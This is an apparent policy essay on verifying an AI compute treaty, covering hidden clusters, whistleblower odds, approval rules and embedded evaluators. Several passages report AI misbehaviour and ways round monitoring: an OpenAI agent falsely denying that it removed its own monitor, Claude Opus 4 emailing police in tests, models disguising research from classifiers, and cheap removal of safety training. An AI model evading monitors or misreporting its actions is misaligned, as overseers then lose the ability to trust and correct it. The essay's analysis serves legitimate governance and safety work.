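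Power readings alone would leave too much room for undeclared work. If the verifier's estimate of total compute were accurate to within 5%, the operator of a site with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000. Baker and colleagues think instruments outside the chips are best suited to the early years of a treaty, when a small undeclared share of compute is tolerable. Later, the same share will be enough to produce more dangerous abilities, because AI needs less compute each year to reach a given level of performance and the supply of compute keeps growing.

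The verifier therefore also needs to know what the AI systems are working on. For known companies, Scher prefers automated methods. An AI system would review all code and experiment logs for forbidden research and report only violations, without revealing trade secrets to human inspectors. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would check the requests, tool use and answers of the models running on the cluster. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems this intrusively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people this way.

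Here, automation gives the verifier an advantage. Two human researchers can discuss a forbidden idea over lunch without leaving a record, but AI systems doing research do all their thinking on chips, where a classifier can read at least some of it. This monitoring has serious weaknesses. A model might disguise its work, the reviewing system might make mistakes or be disloyal itself, and the company would have to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covered everything. Since AI systems can think through research problems on relatively few chips, even a small gap in coverage could be enough to hide forbidden research.

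Scher also wants verifiers to check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A state might discover new methods on a small hidden cluster and then need a large declared one to use them. The check could catch the state then, even if nobody had reported the hidden cluster. It would not catch a state whose hidden cluster was large enough for both the research and the training.

### A hidden cluster

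A large hidden cluster takes hundreds of people to build, supply and pay for, and most of them know something a verifier could check. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods for detecting covert projects. The people in this part of the table therefore need a reporting channel that contractors can use and that works from abroad.

Researchers used to give secret projects away even when they said nothing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the eight proposals they compared would monitor where AI researchers work. But Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs only compute. Such a project need not take any well-known researchers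 away from their jobs, so monitoring where they work would find nothing.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations need less compute, finding hidden clusters is the first task to become impractical, because smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If the invented cluster had 55 builders, suppliers and finance staff instead of 550, the chance of a leak with no researchers involved would fall from 70% to 19%.

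Power supply will also become less revealing. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity, so a state with a nuclear navy might not need the public grid. Computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years a cluster with the same performance would need about 32 megawatts.

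A verifier can't install a meter in a building it doesn't know about, so technical monitoring has to follow chips from the factory until they reach a declared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking worked from the day a treaty began, the verifier would only need to search for chips sold before then.

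Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Much less is known publicly about where chips are than about who owns them, and Epoch AI has located facilities for only 15% of the total. The best remaining source for where the untraced chips went is the people who sold, shipped and financed them. A verifier should approach these people early, before they forget or their companies close.

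### Shared employers, loyalties and cover stories

Multiplying everyone's chance of staying silent assumes that their decisions are independent. People with the same employer have often heard the same explanation, signed the same secrecy agreement and seen what happened to the last person who complained. If one of them believes the cover story, the others probably do too, so the formula overstates the chance of a leak.

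If each of the 220 people at the invented declared cluster independently has a 1% chance of talking, the chance of a leak to the verifier is 89%. If there is instead an even chance that the company's cover story convinces all of them, nobody talks when it works, and each has a 2% chance of talking when it fails. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of a leak falls to 49%. Adding a thousand employees could not raise it above 50%, because half the time none of them sees anything to report.

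For the 20 people left after automation, the same assumption reduces the chance only from 18% to 17%. Automation therefore lowers the chance from 49% to 17%, a smaller drop than the fall from 89% to 18% that the simple formula gives, mainly because the researchers were never as useful to a verifier as their numbers suggested.

Witnesses from separate organisations give the verifier a better chance of hearing from someone, because one cover story or threat is less likely to work on all of them. Suppose the 550 builders, suppliers and finance staff all work for one state company, with an even chance that everyone believes its story and a 0.4% chance per person of talking if they don't. The chance that at least one of them talks to the verifier is 44%. If they work for five unconnected organisations of equal size, each with its own even chance of believing what it hears, that rises to 63%, close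 to the 67% for fully independent people. The chance rises because there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all five organisations believe what they hear, compared with 1 in 2 for the single company.

A verifier with a limited budget should therefore talk to two people at each of five suppliers before it talks to ten people at one. This helps only if the suppliers don't all belong to the same state.

### The people who know least

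Only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count as conspirators, according to *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. The p in the formula is thus the chance that someone recognises the violation multiplied by the chance that they report it if they recognise it.

Compartmentalisation reduces the chance that someone recognises the violation, and it works best on the groups that remain numerous. An electrician needs to know how much power a hall requires but not who will use it. A supplier's accountant needs an invoice that matches a payment. Both could do their jobs just as well if they believed the building was an ordinary datacenter. It is harder to hide the violation from officials, because somebody has to choose the project's aims and use its results, but there are only ten officials in the example. Human researchers fell between these groups, since there were many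 of them and they needed to see at least some results to do their jobs.

The 0.2% for builders, suppliers and finance staff could represent a 10% chance of recognising the violation and a 2% chance of reporting it if they do. If compartmentalisation cut the 10% to 1%, each person's chance of revealing the violation would fall to 0.02%. The hidden cluster's chance of a leak would fall from 70% to 19%, as if nine-tenths of these workers had never worked on it. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether better incentives for whistleblowers could overcome a determined effort of this kind by a major state.

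A verifier could make violations easier to recognise by publishing the address of every declared cluster. A builder could then spot a violation by knowing only that the building was for AI chips and that its address was not on the list. States may resist publishing the addresses of military sites, and a cover story would still deceive builders if it hid that the building was for AI chips.

### Plan A and covert projects

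*Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, depends much less on insiders. It describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group, known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents the deal as a recommendation, not a forecast.

On declared clusters, the plan would replace the missing researchers with outsiders. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see roughly anything one AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the experiments that a company's own researchers can run. A false declaration about a model would then have to survive checks by rival companies, universities and foreign governments, none of which the developer pays. These checks would do more to expose the lie than any plausible reward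 for the ten officials in the example. However, the plan would require companies to give up nearly all their research secrets.

Hidden clusters are harder for the plan to deal with. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) reports that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, half that of the Abilene site, out of a world total of about 200 million.

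The authors rely on this difference to keep the covert project slow. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI progress about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would progress about 36 times more slowly. In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win.

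If a verifier's human sources have a 70% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, a project that would succeed a third of the time when undetected has a 10% chance of success overall. If compartmentalisation reduces the sources' chance to 19%, the overall chance stays at or below 10% only if the project would succeed at most about 12% of the time when undetected. The treaty then depends mostly on limiting the number of chips that disappear before it begins. In a podcast summary about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large datacenters that states could declare. In the scenario, where the world has 200 million H100s, the remaining 1% would be two million.

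Some critics doubt that the covert project would be so slow, since the plan would make most research methods public and the project could use them. The authors accept that methods will leak, and they favour progress through more compute partly because a hidden project can't copy chips. One of them has said that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems have automated coding, because a state would then start with capable AI researchers and need fewer human ones.

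A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected to how the scenario measures success, arguing that China might run a covert project even with little chance of winning, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. Tom Davidson worries more about open withdrawal. According to Larsen, he objects that the plan would let states build up large amounts of compute that they could quickly redirect to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. Insiders would offer little protection against that, because a state that leaves a treaty openly has nothing for them to reveal.

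The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's compute. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts may disagree about the signs of dangerous AI progress. Human sources would often make this problem worse, since an anonymous report of an unlisted building full of chips is much less clear than a radar track. A treaty that relies on such reports needs to specify who investigates them and how quickly the accused state must open the building.

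The essay also warns that governments could use the monitoring of declared clusters to read almost everything people do with AI. Scher's classifiers would raise the same concern unless the verifier could prove that the classifiers reported only violations. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if much more AI use went unrecorded.

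## Rules that keep people in place

A treaty can require companies to keep people in certain roles even where automation could replace them, much as aviation law puts two pilots in the cockpit of an airliner that can largely fly itself. The idea has some support in the industry. White (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more powerful AI systems) so that humans stay in the loop. White was writing to a committee of British MPs on Anthropic's behalf, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. How much such rules would help a verifier depends on what they require people to do.

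### A named approver for every large run

A treaty could require a named person on a register to approve every training run above 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU's AI Act already uses for notifications. The verifier would look for every run of that size in the usage logs and check that it had an approval from someone on the register, dated before the run began. It would also compare the logs with its own power readings.

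In training, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take 29 days to reach the threshold. If an approver needs two days to read the file properly, the rule adds about 7% to the time such a run takes. A site like Abilene, with the power of a million H100s, would reach the threshold in seven hours, so the reading would take far longer than the run. If the site did such runs back to back all year, it would need about 1,260 approvals, enough work for eleven or twelve people. Its chips could do other jobs while a run awaits approval, so the main drawback is delay.

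Treaty drafters should therefore set the threshold according to how many files a person can read. They would have to revisit it often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI abilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable, but as training becomes more efficient, it also lets more dangerous models through without approval.

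Signing can become routine, as it did at American mortgage lenders. In a foreclosure case, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one a minute, without checking what they said. Every document still had a name and a date on it. The scandal broke in 2010, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

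People who are trying to pay attention can also do worse when a machine helps them. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it did not report, and they followed its wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though their other instruments contradicted them. An approver who reads an AI-written summary with a recommendation is in much the same position as the students who had the aid.

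Rarity makes this worse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated X-rays of luggage in 2005. When half the bags contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, but when only one bag in a hundred did, they missed 30%. An approver at an honest company might not see a forbidden run in an entire career. Airport security counters this problem by projecting fake weapons into real X-ray images. The deliberately flawed requests suggested earlier would similarly give approvers something to find, as well as testing them.

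### Two organisations

A stricter rule would require a second approver from another organisation, perhaps a national regulator or the verifier itself. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles on similar terms. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and neither could launch a missile alone.

The verifier would check for both signatures, and for signs that the two approvers had decided separately. The rule gives the verifier a witness whom the company doesn't employ. The ten officials in the earlier examples together had about a 10% chance of revealing a violation. If an outside approver also recognised the violation and had a 50% chance of reporting it, the combined chance would rise to 55%. The 50% is invented, and the outsider would have to see the run to report it. A company that meant to cheat might never submit the run for approval, so the verifier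 would still depend on usage logs and meters to find unapproved runs.

Approval also becomes slower, because the company has to wait for whichever organisation takes longer. If each finishes within a week 90% of the time, both finish within a week only about 80% of the time, and resolving a disagreement could take much longer.

Many hospitals have a version of this rule, which requires two nurses to check certain medicines separately. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital and reported in 2021 that where the rule applied, only about 1% of the checks were independent. Usually, one nurse told the other what the answer should be. The required checks had no measurable effect on errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person flight crews followed a faulty automated aid about as often as people working alone.

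A treaty could require the outside approver to answer a few set questions in writing before seeing the company's decision. These would cover how much compute the run will use, which model it starts from, and what would make the run illegal. The company and the approver's organisation should also use different AI systems to summarise the file, because otherwise both will miss whatever the shared system leaves out.

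### A minimum number of informed staff

A treaty could increase the number of people who know about each large project, instead of the number who must approve it. It might require that at least 100 employees from several departments be able to open the records showing the project's purpose, compute use, starting model and test results. The verifier would choose a few of these employees at random and ask them to open the records in front of it and explain what the project is for.

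This rule slows the run the least, since the run doesn't wait for anybody to finish reading. If 100 people each read for two hours a week, the company loses about five full-time employees' work. But the rule needs many readers to be effective. If each has a 1% chance of revealing a violation, 100 readers give the verifier a 63% chance of hearing about it, and it would take about 230 to reach 90%.

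This works only if employees read the records. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network whose terms included handing over their first-born child, and 98% did not notice. Access logs would show who had opened a file, but employees would soon learn to open files without reading them.

Even people who read the records may leave the reporting to somebody else. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, 85% of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, but only 31% did so when they believed that four others could hear it too. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 84%, about the same as for one person alone. Bystanders can do better in real emergencies. In camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments, Philpot and colleagues found that somebody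 intervened in about nine out of ten, and more often when more people were present. But the 1968 result is probably the better guide here, because employees with a secret, unlike bystanders in the street, can't see whether anyone else is acting. The verifier could reduce the problem by asking each reader separately, at the routine visits described earlier, whether the records match the declaration.

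In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Worse, the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An AI treaty could require similar proof from companies. Their approvers would have to catch, say, 80% of the flawed requests that the verifier inserts, and a company's large runs would be suspended if its approvers caught fewer.

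### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outsiders in without a treaty requiring it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an AI evaluator might want to work inside the company. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while the company trains the model and uses it internally. For example, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident began much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

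METR has the best terms so far. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

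METR is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews with staff.

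METR also has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on it. It used that right over the heavy redactions in its November report, and the British MPs then asked for the full text. White refused, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. A company that won't readily show the evidence to a friendly country's parliament is unlikely to volunteer it to a rival country.

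OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access too, but the company's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

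Apollo's team has a harder time publishing what it hears from employees. It must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally, although it may report that OpenAI declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, the team must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. A treaty verifier could not work under that rule, because it prevents the private conversations in which somebody might reveal a violation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

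Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and pays for computing and equipment. Transluce takes no fee. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about that model. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

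METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to what a treaty would need. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including saved versions of the model and monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

The role of the auditors promised in Washington is much less clearly defined. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as part of a voluntary accord signed in September. The White House's list of deadlines has one line on the auditors, which doesn't specify how many people will do the work, what access they will have, whether they may publish, what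 may be redacted or when they must finish. The word "hire" suggests that the companies will pay.

### Thirty Americans at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. Under the treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that the Americans watched every truck that left the gate to make sure it wasn't carrying a banned SS-20.

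| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | INF inspectors at Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 from Apollo Research, for four months | About 30 at a time |
| Access | Like the company's risk teams | Selected models, records and employees | The gate and perimeter |
| Who gets the findings | The public | The public, in part; OpenAI | Their own government |
| Redactions | By the company, in set categories | By the company, for confidential information | None |
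| Who pays | METR's donors; the company supplies tokens | OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays no fee | The inspecting state |

The Americans saw far less than METR does, but their government could rely on them. It had chosen and paid them, and they had legal immunity much like a diplomat's. The Soviet Union could refuse individuals on limited grounds but could not edit their reports. Most importantly, they only had to decide whether a particular missile was leaving the factory, not whether Soviet missile research was safe.

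A rival state could trust an embedded assessor only if the assessor had similar independence. The rival, or a body in which it had a say, would have to choose the assessor and pay the salary. The assessor would need to be able to speak to any employee alone and send unredacted answers to a short list of questions: did any run exceed the limit, which model did it start from, and who approved it? These answers need not reveal how the company trains its models. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" may be premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The assessor's questions avoid this problem because counting chip-hours is much easier than measuring that risk.

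Choosing the assessor is likely to cause the most trouble. In the database of 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If an agreement between the United States and China followed that precedent, it would put Chinese officials in American AI companies. A company that redacts METR's reports would surely object much more strongly to an official from a rival state reading its files.

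Resident inspectors at a datacenter's gate would be easier to accept, since they wouldn't need to see any code. They could count the racks coming in and check that chips removed as dead no longer worked. They would be good at stopping an operator from diverting chips to a hidden cluster. But checking hardware at the gate wouldn't reveal forbidden research, so the verifier would still need somebody who could read the project's records.

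The number of inspectors needed would also be a problem. The INF Treaty had only one such factory on each side. Thirty inspectors at each of 50 large datacenters would be 1,500 inspectors, about fifteen times as many as the OPCW has. Cameras and seals could replace most of them, and international inspectorates already use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other do.

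Inspectors who stay for years may also begin to see things the company's way. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, but a 2009 internal review led by David Beim found that examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were often reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised. Rotating people helps, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff service for a loss of expertise.

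### AI systems that report violations

If AI systems do the research, they are the ones that see it, so Baker and colleagues propose training automated engineers to report violations. Models can behave this way even when nobody intends it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists and the police in tests that gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing and told it to act boldly.

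One objection is that a state could remove this training. Baker and colleagues reply that removing it takes people, who could then talk. How much that helps depends on how many people are needed. In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for under 20 cents. If the job takes five people, each with a 1% chance of talking, they raise the chance of a leak from 10%, for the ten officials alone, to only 14%. The reply is stronger if the AI systems also refuse to help with their own retraining, because the state might then have to bring in human engineers. Twenty engineers would raise the chance to 26%. But a state could avoid the need for retraining by using an older or downloaded model that never had the training.

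It could also deceive the model without changing its training. A model gets most of its information about the world from its operators, so they could tell it that the treaty permits the run, or give each copy too small a part of the work to recognise what it is. Copies of the same model also tend to react alike. If the story deceives one copy, it will probably deceive the other 29,999 agents on the platform, so they add far less to the chance of a report than the same number of people would.

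False alarms are also a danger. If Anthropic's agents had wrongly reported one in a million of their actions in August 2026, the verifier would have received over a thousand false reports that month from Anthropic alone. And a model's reports are only as reliable as the model. One of OpenAI's agents falsely denied removing its own monitor, and Apollo's team is at OpenAI to find out whether models work covertly against their developers.

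On a declared cluster, the verifier could stage a violation to test whether the AI systems report it, though a model might recognise the test. The verifier could also require the systems to send a regular signed message, and investigate if the messages stopped. On a hidden cluster, the operator can cut their outside connection. Reporting by AI systems could therefore add some leads about declared projects, but it can't replace the electricians and freight agents who might expose a hidden one.

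### Speed, secrets and power

Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could hold back innovation, expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they propose a safeguard against each.

To protect useful research, the proposal would limit verification to large-scale compute use, so most university and medical projects would never need an approver. This limit also leaves out the small experiments behind about half of new training methods, so the treaty would lose some coverage. The burden on research depends heavily on which jobs the rules protect. Two days of reading before a month-long run is a modest burden. A rule that made people do the research themselves, so that they could act as witnesses, would lose most of the benefit of using AI, because AI systems do that work faster.

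Secrets are harder to protect, because everyone who might report a violation might also sell the company's methods. If each of 100 readers had a 0.1% chance of selling them to a rival, the company would face about a 10% chance of losing them. Baker and colleagues favour technology that lets a verifier confirm facts without seeing the underlying models, data or code. A company could similarly show human readers a project's purpose, size and test results but not its code. This would let them recognise most violations without learning enough to build a competing model.

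The concern about power is most serious when two organisations must give approval. If the outside approver works for the verifier, the verifier can stop a country's largest training runs, delay one company to help another, or demand favours in return for its signature. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to agree before anyone uses a verification tool to enforce the rules. That would prevent one official from blocking a run, but it could also let a single friendly government protect a cheat. A treaty could instead let the outsider read the file and report on it, but not refuse approval. The verifier could then no longer stop a forbidden run before it started, and governments would have to decide together how to respond to the report.
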